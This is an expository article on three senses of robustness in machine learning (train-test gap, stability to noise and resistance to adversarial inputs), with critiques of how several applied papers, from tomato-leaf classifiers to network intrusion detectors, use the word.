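# Three meanings of robustness in applied machine learning: the generalisation gap, stability to noise and resistance to adversarial inputs

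## Three things called robustness, and how each is measured

In machine learning, robustness is the degree to which a model keeps working when something changes, but people use the word for three different kinds of change. The first is a change of examples, where a robust model does about as well on new cases as on the cases it learned from. The second is accidental damage to the input, such as grain in a photograph or hiss in a recording. The third, which security researchers usually mean, is damage designed to make the model fail. Each kind of robustness is measured differently, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. Under one encyclopedia definition, a model is robust if its training and test errors match closely or if it is stable under noise, and standards bodies and lawmakers have their own wordings.

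### A classifier, a loss and a split

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ (a photograph, an email, a row of laboratory values) and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam". Each example also has a correct label $y$, usually supplied by a person. A loss $\ell(f(x),y)$ is a number that measures how bad the classifier's answer is. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Its average over a set of examples is the fraction the classifier gets wrong.

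Counting mistakes is a good way to judge a classifier, but finding the classifier that makes the fewest is in general computationally intractable. Training programs therefore minimise a substitute loss. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, describe the hinge loss, which is zero when the classifier is right by a comfortable margin and grows linearly as its score moves towards the wrong side. It is never smaller than the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, so reducing the hinge loss also lowers an upper bound on the number of mistakes. The two losses are still different quantities, so anyone who reports a loss has to say which one.

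Before training, the developer splits the labelled examples into a training set and a test set. The training program fits the classifier to the training set, and the developer uses the test set only after the fitting is over. Many developers hold back a third set for tuning the program's settings. Training error is the share of training examples the classifier gets wrong, and test error is the share of test examples it gets wrong. The split is needed because a classifier can memorise its training examples, as a lookup table does when it stores every one of them and so has a training error of zero but is useless on anything else.

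### The generalisation gap

The usual assumption is that the examples are i.i.d., short for independent and identically distributed: each one, training or test, is a separate draw from a single unchanging source $D$. The generalisation gap is then

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\ell(f(x),y)}_{\text{population risk}}\;-\;\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)}_{\text{average training loss}}$$

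Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over everything the source could produce, and the sum runs over the $n$ training examples. The classifier stays fixed and is applied to new, unaltered examples, such as photographs or emails, from the same source as the training examples.

Nobody can compute the population risk either, since nobody has the whole of $D$. Developers instead estimate the gap by subtracting training error from error on a test set. (Bandeira and colleagues subtract in the other order, so a classifier that has memorised its training set has a negative gap under their definition.) The estimate can be rough. If a classifier's true error is 10% and the test set has 1,000 examples, chance alone will often put the test error anywhere between 8% and 12%. With 100 examples, the range is about 4% to 16%, so a reported gap of one percentage point on a small test set is hard to distinguish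 from no gap. And if the developer tried fifty classifiers and kept whichever did best on the test set, that classifier's test error tends to be lower than its true error.

The generalisation gap appears because the program chooses the classifier by looking at the training examples. If someone had fixed the classifier before looking at any data, those examples would be as good a test as any others, and the gap would average zero. How large the gap can get depends on how much choice the program had. Rademacher complexity measures this choice by how closely the best-fitting classifier in the family can match random plus or minus signs attached to the examples. In the bound that Bandeira and colleagues prove, for losses between 0 and 1, the population risk exceeds the average training loss by at most twice this complexity plus a term for an unlucky sample, which at 95% confidence and 10,000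 examples is about 1.2 percentage points. The random signs don't alter the inputs, and the bound has no term for the effect of noise in them.

A gap is also a difference between two errors, so it doesn't measure how large they are. A classifier that guesses at random between two labels is wrong half the time on both the training set and new data, so its gap is zero. A classifier with 1% training error and 6% test error is far more useful, even though its gap is five percentage points.

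### Random noise in the input

Noise stability is about the same inputs in worse condition. The quantity is the expected loss after a random change $\eta$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\;\ell(f(x+\eta),\,y)$$

For an image, $\eta$ might be a separate draw from a normal distribution for each pixel, with a standard deviation that the tester chooses. The tester adds noise to the test set and counts the mistakes again, perhaps over several draws. The photograph and its correct label stay fixed, while the noise varies independently of the classifier. Blur and fog are not added pixel by pixel, so the tester replaces $x+\eta$ with a blurred or fogged copy of $x$.

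Both the loss under noise and its increase over the loss without noise matter. In *Machine Learning Testing*, a survey of 144 papers, Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) define robustness as a similar difference, the system's probability of being right minus the same probability after a perturbation. The perturbation may affect the training data or the program code as well as the input, and the definition doesn't specify whether it is random or malicious. A higher "robustness" value means a less robust system, and the coin-tossing classifier again gets a perfect score of zero.

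### The worst alteration within a limit

Now let an opponent choose the change. The expected worst loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\ell(f(x+\delta),\,y)$$

where $\delta$ is the alteration and $\varepsilon$ the limit on its size. The input and its label are again fixed, but for each input the opponent searches all the permitted alterations for the one that does the most harm. With the 0-1 loss, an example counts as a mistake if even one permitted alteration makes the classifier err; such an altered input is an adversarial example. The share of examples that survive is the adversarial accuracy.

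The double bars stand for a norm, which is a measure of size, and two norms are common. The Euclidean norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $\delta$. The infinity norm is the largest single entry, ignoring its sign. For $\delta=(3,4)$ they are 5 and 4. The choice of norm matters much more for images. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 1. Under an infinity-norm limit of 8/255, the opponent can change every number by up to that amount, and the Euclidean norm of the whole change can then reach about 1.7. Under a Euclidean limit of 0.5, the opponent can change one number by 0.5 or change all of them by less than 0.01 each. A classifier can resist attacks under one of these limits and fail under the other. An adversarial accuracy can therefore be interpreted only alongside its threat model, the statement of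 which alterations the opponent may make and what the opponent knows about the classifier.

Both formulas with an altered input keep the label $y$ unchanged, which assumes that the alteration doesn't change the correct answer. Vepakomma's lecture notes, *Robustness in train and test time*, build this assumption into the setup by allowing only transformations that preserve the true nature of the data. In the notes' example, a neural network classified a photograph of a hog as "hog" with a probability of about 99.6%. An alteration about one sixty-fourth the size of the image, too faint for a person to notice, changed the network's answer.

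Random noise of the same size would very probably not have changed the prediction, and a linear classifier shows why. It multiplies each of the $d$ input numbers by a weight and adds the results. Some random changes raise the total and others lower it, so they mostly cancel. An opponent who knows the weights can change every number in the direction that does harm. For the same Euclidean length, the opponent's change moves the total about $\sqrt{d}$ times as far as a typical random one, or about 55 times as far when $d$ is 3,072. Neural networks are not linear, but the comparison is a fair guide over short distances.

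The worst loss is never below the ordinary loss, because the opponent may leave the input unchanged. It is also never below the loss under noise if the noise stays within the opponent's limit. Noise often exceeds that limit. For example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each of 3,072 numbers has a total length of about 5.5. The generalisation gap has no fixed order relative to these losses.

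Nobody can try every alteration of a large image, so researchers use a program called an attack to search for a harmful one. A successful attack proves that the classifier fails on that example, but a weak attack may miss harmful alterations that exist. Adversarial accuracy measured this way is therefore an upper estimate, and a better attack can only lower it.

### The same answer and the right answer

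Some definitions of robustness don't require correct predictions. Zhang and colleagues define local adversarial robustness as an unchanged prediction, meaning $f(x')=f(x)$ for every $x'$ within the limit around $x$. This definition doesn't use the true label $y$, so a program that answers "cat" to every picture satisfies it at every input and every limit.

Adversarial accuracy requires $f(x')=y$ for every permitted input $x'$. Because $x$ itself is permitted, the classifier must be right on the original and keep the same answer on every altered version. If a classifier is right on 80% of a test set and keeps its answer under every permitted alteration on 70%, its adversarial accuracy could be anything from 50% to 70%, depending on how far the two groups overlap. Noise results can be confused in the same way, because some papers count changed predictions and others count mistakes, and a changed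 prediction can correct a mistake.

### Distribution shift

All three measures start from the source $D$ that supplied the training data. In use, the data often come from somewhere else. Distribution shift is a difference between the two sources, and its cost is the loss on the new source $D'$ minus the loss on $D$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D'}\,\ell(f(x),y)\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\ell(f(x),y)$$

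Vepakomma gives the example of dogs photographed in a forest and on roads. A classifier could have almost no generalisation gap on forest photos and still do terribly on road photos, and a test set of forest photos would not reveal the problem. People say a model "does not generalise" both when it has a large generalisation gap and when it does badly on a different kind of data, which is one reason the two failures get mixed up.

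Noise is a simple kind of shift, since adding it to every input creates a new data source. Attacks fit this description less well because the opponent chooses the alterations to suit the classifier, so a different classifier would face different inputs. Vepakomma reports that image classifiers' accuracy on a new dataset tends to rise linearly with their accuracy on the old one, but is slightly lower. Part of this loss of accuracy under shift may occur simply because the new pictures are harder.

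### Three invented models

The figures in this table are made up. They describe a case where the true worst alteration of every test image is known, which is impossible in practice, and where the noise stays within the attacker's limit.

| Model | Training error | Test error | Estimated gap | Test error with random noise | Test error after the worst alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 21% | **1 point** | 35% | 90% |
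| B | 2% | 8% | 6 points | **10%** | 95% |
| C | 10% | 22% | 12 points | 25% | **45%** |

Model A has the smallest generalisation gap but makes more than twice as many mistakes as B on unmodified test images. Noise barely affects B, but an adversary can make it misclassify 19 images out of 20. C looks like a clear case of memorisation if judged by its gap, yet it is the only one of the three that would be of much use under attack. Each model is the most robust of the three by one measure, so each developer could truthfully advertise it that way.

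### Where the word came from

Statisticians used the word "robust" before machine learning researchers did. In the late 1940s George Box worked in an Imperial Chemical Industries laboratory that flexed rubber and plastic until they broke. The standard analyses assumed independent errors that follow a bell curve, and Box doubted that this held for breaking strength, which depends on a sample's weakest point. His 1953 paper showed that when data violated the assumption, tests that compare averages were hardly affected, while tests that compare variances, the spread of the data, went badly wrong. He therefore likened checking the variances before comparing the averages to "putting to sea in a rowing boat" to find out whether an ocean liner could safely sail. Box (1981), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recalls the paper as the first to use "robust" for insensitivity to violated assumptions.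 Kafadar (2003), in *John Tukey and Robustness*, says it seems to have been the first.

Soon after, in 1960, the statistician John Tukey studied how outliers affect the usual estimates when a small share of the data comes from a second bell curve three times as wide. Huber (1992), in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, a reprint of his 1964 paper, worked out estimators that lie between the mean and the median and are, in a sense he made precise, the most robust for data contaminated like this. For example, the readings 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 have a mean and median of 3. If someone types 500 for the 5, the mean jumps to 102 and the median stays at 3. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, credits Huber with the first general mathematical definitions of what it means for a model to be approximately valid. In this work, the bad data are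 in the set used for learning. The closest parallel in machine learning is a training set that someone has tampered with, which is a separate problem from a noisy or altered input to a trained classifier.

Software engineers have their own meaning of robustness, which IEEE's glossary *Software Engineering Terminology* (1990) defines as the "degree to which" a system works correctly despite "invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions". Ladkin (2020), in *Robustness of software*, points out that this wording makes "is this system robust?" a badly formed question, and that we should ask how robust it is. He also distinguishes invalid inputs from mistaken ones. A body temperature of −30°C in a hospital database is invalid. If a nurse types 36 when the thermometer showed 38, the value is mistaken but still valid.

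By that standard, most of what machine-learning researchers test is valid input. A grainy photograph is still a valid image, and so is the altered photograph of the hog, as long as every pixel stays within its range. Zhang and colleagues quote the IEEE wording and say that their own definition adopts "a similar spirit"; a stronger claim would be hard to defend. Neither Box's usage nor the glossary's concerns the gap between training and test error.

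## An encyclopedia definition and the papers that use the word the same way

The best-known online encyclopedia does include that gap in its definition. As of June 2026, its article on robustness in computer science starts with the software engineering meaning, citing the IEEE glossary. A short passage on machine learning then calls an algorithm robust if either its test error is "consistent with the training error" or its performance "is stable after adding some noise to the dataset". The passage also mentions adversarial attacks as a reason for the growing interest in the robustness of neural networks, but the definition does not include them.

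The reference for the two conditions is a question on ResearchGate, a networking site where researchers answer one another's questions. The question, "What is the definition of the robustness of a machine learning algorithm?", is credited to El Sayed Mahmoud and is weak support for a definition. Near the top of the article, the words "robust machine learning" link to the encyclopedia's page on overfitting, which happens when a model learns quirks of its training examples that don't recur in new data. The link fits the first condition much better than the second, since a model can lose accuracy under noise without having overfitted.

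### What the "or" permits

A developer can call an algorithm robust if it passes either of the two tests, so a critic who disputes that has to show that it fails both.

All three invented models from the earlier table would meet the definition, A because its gap is small, and B and C because they are stable under noise. B would meet it despite failing almost completely under attack. The program that answers "cat" to every picture would pass both the gap test and the noise test.

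The definition also doesn't quantify "consistent" or "stable", and "adding some noise to the dataset" can mean two different experiments. The tester can add noise to the inputs of a finished model, which measures noise stability, or corrupt the training data and fit the model again, which is closer to the problem Huber studied. For example, a program might label each new case by copying the label of the most similar training example. If the classes are far apart, a little noise in the input does no harm, but flipping a tenth of the training labels will make about a tenth of the program's answers wrong.

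The introductory chapter *Machine Learning Robustness* (2024) defines robustness differently, as stable performance across "varied and unexpected environmental conditions". It treats robustness as a complement to generalisability. A small gap on a random test split would not meet this definition, because such a split contains nothing unexpected.

### Tomato leaves

Several applied papers nevertheless treat a small gap, or similar scores on different splits, as evidence of robustness. The examples below can't show how common this usage is. The papers on tomato leaves, circuit boards and road surfaces don't cite the encyclopedia article, so their usage probably came from elsewhere.

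Qiu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Research on image recognition of tomato leaf diseases based on improved AlexNet*, adapted AlexNet, an image network from 2012, to recognise diseases in photographs of tomato leaves. They began with 13,038 photographs. They evened out the classes by removing some photographs from the large classes and adding rotated, cropped and flipped copies to the small ones, which brought the total to 18,363.

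Their "robustness analysis" is a ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the images into ten parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the other nine. Mean accuracy was 98.89% in training and 98.88% in testing. They take the tiny difference as a sign of stability and reliability, and conclude that the model has good robustness. Elsewhere they use the word in a different sense, crediting the model with "robustness advantages" because its accuracy fluctuated less during training than that of its rivals.

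Cross-validation is a sensible way to estimate accuracy on new data from the same source, because the estimate depends less on one lucky split. It is also used as a measure of robustness in official rules for chemical models. But the ten test sets all come from the same collection, so cross-validation doesn't test the model on other kinds of data. Qiu and colleagues show Gaussian noise as one of the ways they altered images to enlarge the dataset, but they report no separate accuracy for noisy photographs.

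The copies could also make the gap look smaller than it is. The main test set contains 1,800 of the 18,363 images, so the researchers split the collection after adding the copies. They don't say whether they kept all the copies of one leaf on the same side of the split. If they separated them, the training set included turned or flipped versions of some test leaves, and a network that had memorised those leaves would appear to generalise.

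The ten test scores are also oddly close together, all within 0.18 percentage points. With at most about 1,800 images in each part, chance alone would typically move a score about a quarter of a point away from the average. Qiu and colleagues do not explain why the scores are closer than that.

The researchers acknowledge a more basic limit, which is that all the photographs show leaves with the background removed. They leave recognition in natural surroundings to future work, and they assume one disease per leaf. A grower's photograph would include soil, shadows and neighbouring plants, and perhaps two diseases at once. A gap of 0.01 points doesn't show whether the network would classify most such photographs correctly.

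### Circuit boards

Mei, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Prediction Method for Scattering Parameters of Rigid-Flex PCBs Based on ANN*, predict a quantity for which "robust" is harder to interpret. Scattering parameters describe how much of a signal a circuit-board line reflects and how much it passes on at each frequency. Their network, meant to replace a slow simulator, predicts a 201-point curve from six measurements of the copper grid under the line (its widths, spacings and angles).

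They simulated 480 designs for each of two kinds of line and set 80 aside for testing. They randomly split the remaining 400 into training and validation sets five times, in a ratio of four to one. In each run, the training and validation errors settled at similar values. From this they conclude that the method has "strong generalization capability and robustness".

One should expect a small gap from this network. It passes the six inputs through two layers of only two units each, so just two numbers determine all 201 points of a predicted curve. That leaves little room to memorise 320 training designs. The 80 test designs are a fair check on the intended use, and the network's average errors on them were below 1% in two standard measures of signal quality. But they come from the same simulator as the training designs, and their grid dimensions lie within the training ranges.

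Stability to noise could also be tested here. Etched copper lines rarely come out exactly as wide as drawn, so one could enter slightly wrong widths and measure how far the predicted curve moves. Mei and colleagues report no such test. The similar training and validation errors don't show stability to noise, because both sets contain exact dimensions.

### COVID-19 X-rays

Bhuiyan, Azam and colleagues (2023), in *Deep learning-based analysis of COVID-19 X-ray images*, come closer to using both halves of the encyclopedia definition. Their network sorts 7,135 chest X-rays into COVID-19, pneumonia, tuberculosis and normal. It reached 95.18% accuracy on cleaned-up images, 92.23% after the researchers reduced the quality of those images by 75%, and 89.69% on the raw images. They argue that accuracy above 89% in all three cases is evidence that the model is robust.

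This does test damaged inputs, but the result looks worse when expressed as an error rate. Reducing the quality raised it from 4.8% to 7.8%, an increase of more than half.

A separate "robustness assessment" changes the size of the training set. Accuracy was 95.18% with 70% of the images used for training and 20% for testing, and 95.04% with 60% and 30%. The researchers again take the similar scores as evidence of robustness. This experiment tests whether the method can manage with about 700 fewer training images. The evidence for that is weak, because with test sets of 1,427 and 2,141 images a difference of a full point could easily arise by chance. The experiment also doesn't measure the generalisation gap, since it compares one test score with another. Other figures in the paper give a gap of about 3.2 points, with accuracy of 98.26% in training and 95.04% in testing.

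The source of the images matters more than the split ratio. Bhuiyan and colleagues used a dataset merged from four public sources. The normal and pneumonia images came from children aged one to five at a hospital in Guangzhou, while the COVID-19 and tuberculosis images came from other collections. If those other patients were mostly older, the network could tell many COVID-19 cases from healthy ones by the size of the chest. It could also learn to recognise images made with a particular hospital's equipment. A random split puts such clues in both the training and test sets whatever the ratio, and they may well remain visible to the network when image quality is reduced. Testing whether the network relies on them would require images of all four kinds of case from the same hospital and age group.

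### Road surfaces

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Research on Road Surface Recognition Algorithm Based on Vehicle Vibration Data*, at first use "generalisation" and "robustness" for different tests. Their network identifies the type of road from a vehicle's vibrations. On a public dataset with three road types, five-fold cross-validation gave a mean accuracy of 99.90% in training and 96.47% in testing, and they use the 3.43-point difference to judge generalisation. To test robustness, they add Gaussian noise to the signal and measure accuracy again.

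Accuracy was 99.3% without noise, 98.33% at a noise intensity of 0.10, 92.67% at 0.20, 72.33% at 0.50 and 61.33% at 1.00. Guessing would get about a third of the answers right. No one could have predicted from the gap of 3.43 points where this decline would begin.

Cui and colleagues call the result good, and say that accuracy drops significantly only under "extreme noise conditions". The result looks worse in light of the signal-to-noise ratios they report. At an intensity of 0.20, the error rate rises from 0.7% to 7.3%, although the signal still has about 120 times the power of the noise (a ratio of 20.8 decibels). At 1.00, the "extreme" end of the test, the signal has nearly five times the power of the noise. The researchers don't compare these levels with the noise in a real vehicle's sensors, so it is hard to say which figures matter in practice.

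Cui and colleagues don't keep to this distinction later in the paper. They say that the noise test, the cross-validation and a check that the three classes are about equally large together confirm that the network hasn't overfitted. Equal classes don't prevent a network from memorising its training examples, and a network that has memorised them may still tolerate noise. They also use "robustness" for steady accuracy at 10, 20 and 30 km/h, but they don't say whether a network trained at one speed had to recognise roads at another, which would be a harder test.

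The split is a problem here as well. The researchers cut the recordings into overlapping windows of 20,000 readings to get more examples, and their description suggests that they divided the windows into training and test sets afterwards. Some test windows would then share part of their signal with training windows, which would make both the test accuracy and the gap look better than they should.

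### Low variation in unfamiliar places

Similar scores across many splits are more informative when the test data come from a different place than the training data. In *Environmental Feature Engineering and Statistical Validation for ML-Based Path Loss Prediction*, Ethier, Châteauvert and colleagues (2025) predict how much a radio signal weakens between transmitter and receiver. Using measurements from drives in and around six British towns and cities, they trained on five places and tested on the sixth. They repeated each test 20 times, each time with new starting weights and a new random division into training and validation data.

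With eight input features, the network's typical error over the six places was 7.0 decibels, or a factor of about five in signal power. A standard propagation model, P.1812, had an error of 11.3 decibels on the same places. When the researchers trained the network on all six places and tested it on measurements from ten regions of Canada, the error was 6.7 decibels. They call their models robust because the error varied little over the 20 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.2 decibels in each test.

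The low variation by itself shows that the result doesn't depend much on the luck of training, but a network that was badly wrong in every run would have low variation too. The evidence is strong mainly because the network was tested in new places, and much less because the runs were repeated. The average error was 6.3 decibels in Southampton and 7.8 in Stevenage, a difference many times larger than the usual variation between runs. If Ethier and colleagues had split all the measurements at random, every place would have appeared in the training data, and nobody would have learned that Stevenage was harder to predict.

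They also trained the eight-feature network 200 times to see how bad an unlucky run could be. Errors in Canada ranged from 6.49 to 7.63 decibels. The worst run also had the worst score on the British validation data, so choosing networks by validation score would have ruled it out.

### A modest gap and a failure at another school

Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Limited Structural Reliability in Public Educational Prediction Benchmarks*, measured both the train-test gap and the loss on unfamiliar groups. They audited seven public datasets used to predict educational outcomes such as grades and dropping out. One of them, UCI Student, contains the final grades (from 0 to 20) of 649 students at two schools.

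Grades are numbers, so Ma and Zhang report $R^2$ where a classifier would have an error rate:

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is a student's grade, $\hat y_i$ the prediction and $\bar y$ the average grade. Perfect predictions give 1. Predicting the average for everyone gives 0, and doing worse than that gives a negative number.

The researchers first made 100 random splits, each with 80% of the students for training and 20% for testing. On UCI Student, a linear model had a mean $R^2$ of 0.347 in training and 0.242 in testing, a gap of 0.105. They then trained the model on one school and tested it on the other, in both directions. The mean $R^2$ was −0.097, which means that the model's predictions were worse, on average, than predicting the average grade for every student.

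| Dataset | Records | $R^2$ on random test splits | Train-test gap in $R^2$ | $R^2$ on held-out groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Student | 649 | 0.242 | 0.105 | −0.097 |
| OULAD (online courses) | 32,593 | 0.471 | 0.008 | 0.410 |
| Higher Ed | 145 | 0.041 | 0.552 | −8.79 |

The gap of 0.105 is nearly a third of the training value, but the loss from changing schools was 0.339, more than three times as large. Ma and Zhang conclude that ordinary overfitting can't explain the failure, because the model did adequately on unseen students as long as both schools were in the training data.

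Some of the loss may come from having less data. A random split trains the model on about 519 students, while training on the smaller school uses only 226, with more than 50 input features. Lack of data is probably not the whole explanation, because ridge regression, a linear method that limits overfitting by penalising large weights, still scored −0.094. The best of the four methods, a random forest of many decision trees, reached only 0.018.

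Ma and Zhang also caution that the test is especially severe with only two schools, because the model has to apply what it learned from one school to a different one. They add that the cause of the failure is unclear. The model may have learned patterns peculiar to one school that looked like general facts about students, or the relationship between the inputs and the grades may differ between the schools. In either case, the random split made the model look more useful for a new school than it was.

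The other rows suggest that the gap has some value. On OULAD, which comes from online courses, the gap was tiny and the model lost little on unfamiliar course groups. On Higher Ed, which has only 145 records, the gap was large and the result on new courses was disastrous. Across the three datasets, a larger gap went with a larger loss, but the gap was a poor guide to the size of the loss, and three datasets are too few to establish a rule.

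A test on held-out groups can also mislead. On a dataset of exam results from three Indian education boards, the linear model's score fell from 0.438 on random splits to −0.060 on an unfamiliar board. Much of that drop came from the choice of model, since gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, still scored 0.351 on the unfamiliar board. On a dataset of records from an online learning platform, the linear model first scored −2.03 on unfamiliar topics. Ma and Zhang traced this to the input columns that named the topics. A held-out topic's column had the same value in every training example, so the model could learn nothing sensible from it. Without those columns, the model scored 0.484 and the dataset passed.

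Ma and Zhang list "algorithmic robustness" among the properties their audit doesn't cover. Yet they recommend interpreting a held-out test with three groups or fewer as a stress test of "out-of-distribution robustness", meaning performance on data from a different source.

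## An intrusion detector judged by training and test accuracy

An intrusion detector monitors network traffic and raises an alarm when the traffic looks like an attack. In *Towards a secure Metaverse*, Vashisht, Rani and Shabaz (2025) infer their detector's robustness from its training and test accuracy. The detector, a hybrid of a random forest and a neural network, scored 99.98% in training and 99.99% in testing, and they write that such comparable high values "imply robust performance". Since attackers want to avoid detection, one would instead expect a "robust" detector to be hard to fool.

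The researchers used CIC-IDS2017, five days of traffic with staged attacks that the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity recorded in July 2017. Each record describes a flow, meaning one exchange between two machines, using about 80 numbers such as its duration and packet sizes. The researchers want to protect internet-of-things devices such as wearables and home sensors, but the recorded network consisted of ordinary Windows, Linux and Macintosh computers, according to *Evaluation of Machine Learning Techniques for Traffic Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*.

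Vashisht and colleagues removed duplicate records, kept the features that a random forest ranked most useful, and used 67% of the records for training and 33% for testing. They compared the hybrid with five standard methods. In the table, precision is the share of alarms that correspond to real attacks, and recall is the share of attacks that set off an alarm. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

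| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 87.45% | 87.51% | 7.67% | 98% | 1.1% |
| Decision tree | 100% | 99.96% | 98% | 98% | 1.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 99.86% | 99.80% | 89% | 91% | 1.0% |
| Logistic regression | 99.16% | 99.14% | 77% | 26% | 1.1% |
| Random forest | 99.92% | 99.87% | 100% | 88% | 1.1% |
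| Hybrid | 99.98% | 99.99% | 100% | 99.97% | unclear |

None of the six gaps is larger than 0.06 percentage points. Naive Bayes, which treats each feature as an independent clue, was slightly more accurate in testing than in training, but about 12 of every 13 alarms it raised were false. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, had a gap of 0.02 points but missed 74% of the attacks. Its training and test accuracies are both high and comparable, so it is also robust by the researchers' criterion.

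Vashisht and colleagues also print F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number. They give 39% for nearest neighbours and 93% for logistic regression, but the scores calculated from the precision and recall are about 90% and 39%. Some entries may be printed one row too high.

### When attacks are rare

Logistic regression can miss most attacks and still be 99% accurate only if attacks are rare. Let $\pi$ be the share of attacks among the test records, and let $A$, $P$ and $R$ be accuracy, precision and recall. Missed attacks make up $\pi(1-R)$ of all records and false alarms make up $\pi R(1/P-1)$. Together they are all the errors, so

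$$\pi=\frac{1-A}{1-2R+R/P}$$

For naive Bayes this gives $0.1249/11.82$, or about 1.1%. The other four standard methods give nearly the same value, which is good evidence that precision and recall refer to the attacks. The hybrid's figures are so close to 100% that rounding error makes the calculation unreliable.

A program that never raises an alarm would therefore detect no attacks but still be about 99% accurate on this test, with no gap between training and test accuracy. It would score more than 11 points higher than naive Bayes and within about 0.2 points of logistic regression.

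The dataset as a whole has a far higher share of attacks than this. *A hybrid approach for intrusion detection in vehicular networks* counts 2,273,097 harmless records out of 2,830,743, which leaves about 20% attacks. The difference may arise because Vashisht and colleagues used only part of the data, which comes in separate files for different days and half-days. Jo and Kim (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Lightweight, Sparse Autoencoder-Based Classifiers for Edge Network Devices*, left out three of these files because more than 98% of their records were harmless. The cleaning is another possible explanation, because Vashisht and colleagues handled outliers with a statistical rule, and many outliers in data like these may be attacks.

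The hybrid's recall of 99.97% doesn't fit the first explanation. The three files contain about 4,200 attack records, made up of web attacks, infiltration and botnet traffic. A third of them would be about 1,400, and missing one would already lower recall to 99.93%. If the five standard methods were tested on these files, the hybrid was either tested on something else or scored differently, and in both cases its lead over them is hard to interpret.

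The same problem can occur among the attacks themselves, when one kind is much rarer than the rest. Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, studied 3.6 million flows from an internet-of-things testbed. Of the 741,907 attack flows, only 1,611 were DNS beaconing, in which an infected device quietly contacts its controller through look-ups of internet names. When they limited their four models to traffic behaviour, such as volume and timing, all four missed every beaconing flow in the test data. That failure barely affects overall recall, because beaconing makes up about 0.2% of the attacks.

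### Near-identical traffic on both sides of the split

Vashisht and colleagues removed exact duplicates, but near-duplicates remain because an attack session often produces many flows with nearly identical statistics. *Efficient Network Representation for GNN-based Intrusion Detection* (2023) reports that flows from the same user in CIC-IDS2017 are highly similar, and advises against splitting them at random. Vashisht and colleagues don't mention keeping sessions together. If they split the records at random, as is usual, the training set probably contained near-copies of many test records.

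A random split can raise detection scores by a little or a lot. In the preprint *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) removed 384,746 exact duplicates from a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017. With a random split, a random forest detected 100.0% of attacks and a small neural network 99.9%. When the models were trained on earlier traffic and tested on later traffic, the rates were 99.5% and 96.2%. Roy and Minu found that splitting individual flows at random raised the recall of one tree-based model by up to 14 points, compared with a stricter test that kept each recording session on one side of the split.

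Some features may also be useful only on the recorded network. Vashisht and colleagues ranked destination port among the most important features. Zaro removed port numbers because a model can use them to recognise the staged attacks. Roy and Minu's models did better on unseen sessions when ports and application details were removed, but the results varied so much between runs that the improvement is uncertain. As with the chest X-rays, a random split wouldn't reveal such a shortcut.

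### Attacks on similar detectors

Vashisht and colleagues report no test with noise or altered attacks. Zaro tested four detectors against both: two built from decision trees (a random forest and XGBoost) and two neural networks (a 1D-CNN and an FT-Transformer). He set each detector to raise a false alarm on about 1% of harmless traffic. At that rate, if 1% of traffic were attacks, about half of all alarms would be false.

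In Zaro's threat model, the attacker can change 42 of the 82 features, mainly those that depend on what the attacker's own machine sends and when. The victim's replies and the protocol fields stay fixed. The moderate limit lets the attacker roughly double a typical feature. The large limit allows a fivefold change, which Zaro treats as a stress test rather than a realistic attack. The table gives the share of attack flows that each detector caught, averaged over five runs.

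| Detector | Unaltered attacks | Random changes, large limit | Strongest attack, moderate limit | Strongest attack, large limit | Kinds of attack absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% | 40.2% |
| 1D-CNN | 99.9% | 96.7% | 90.9% | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| FT-Transformer | 99.9% | 98.8% | 94.6% | 66.7% | 22.8% |

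All four detectors detected at least 99.9% of the unaltered test attacks. Their detection rates in training can't have been more than 0.1 points higher, so nobody could have used the gap to predict which of them would fail. At the large limit, random changes lowered the 1D-CNN's detection rate by about three points, while adversarially chosen changes of the same size lowered it by more than 80.

The tree-based detectors held up much better. Weak attacks don't explain this, because Zaro also used an exact search that can prove that no permitted change would get a flow past the detector. At the moderate limit, it proved this for at least 99.8% of the sampled flows with either detector. This figure is a lower bound on adversarial accuracy, which an ordinary attack can't provide. Zaro suspects that the trees rely on features the attacker can't change, but he hasn't checked. If he is right, an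 attacker who could change those features might do better.

Those results are weak evidence of how well the detectors catch unfamiliar attacks. Zaro retrained the detectors six times, each time leaving out one family of attacks, and tested them on the missing family. XGBoost matched the random forest under the strongest attacks but caught only about half as many from unfamiliar families. The results also depended heavily on chance. The FT-Transformer detected 88% of unfamiliar botnet flows in one run and none in the other four. Zaro had planned to use altered attacks as a substitute for new ones, but changed the subject of his study when the two gave such different results.

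*RobEns*, a peer-reviewed study in *Sensors*, tested four attacks on detectors trained on a different traffic dataset, UNSW-NB15. The random forest again kept the highest adversarial accuracy. Neither study shows how Vashisht and colleagues' hybrid would perform under attack. It combines a random forest with a neural network, and Zaro's results for those two kinds of model were very different.

### Altered traffic must still work

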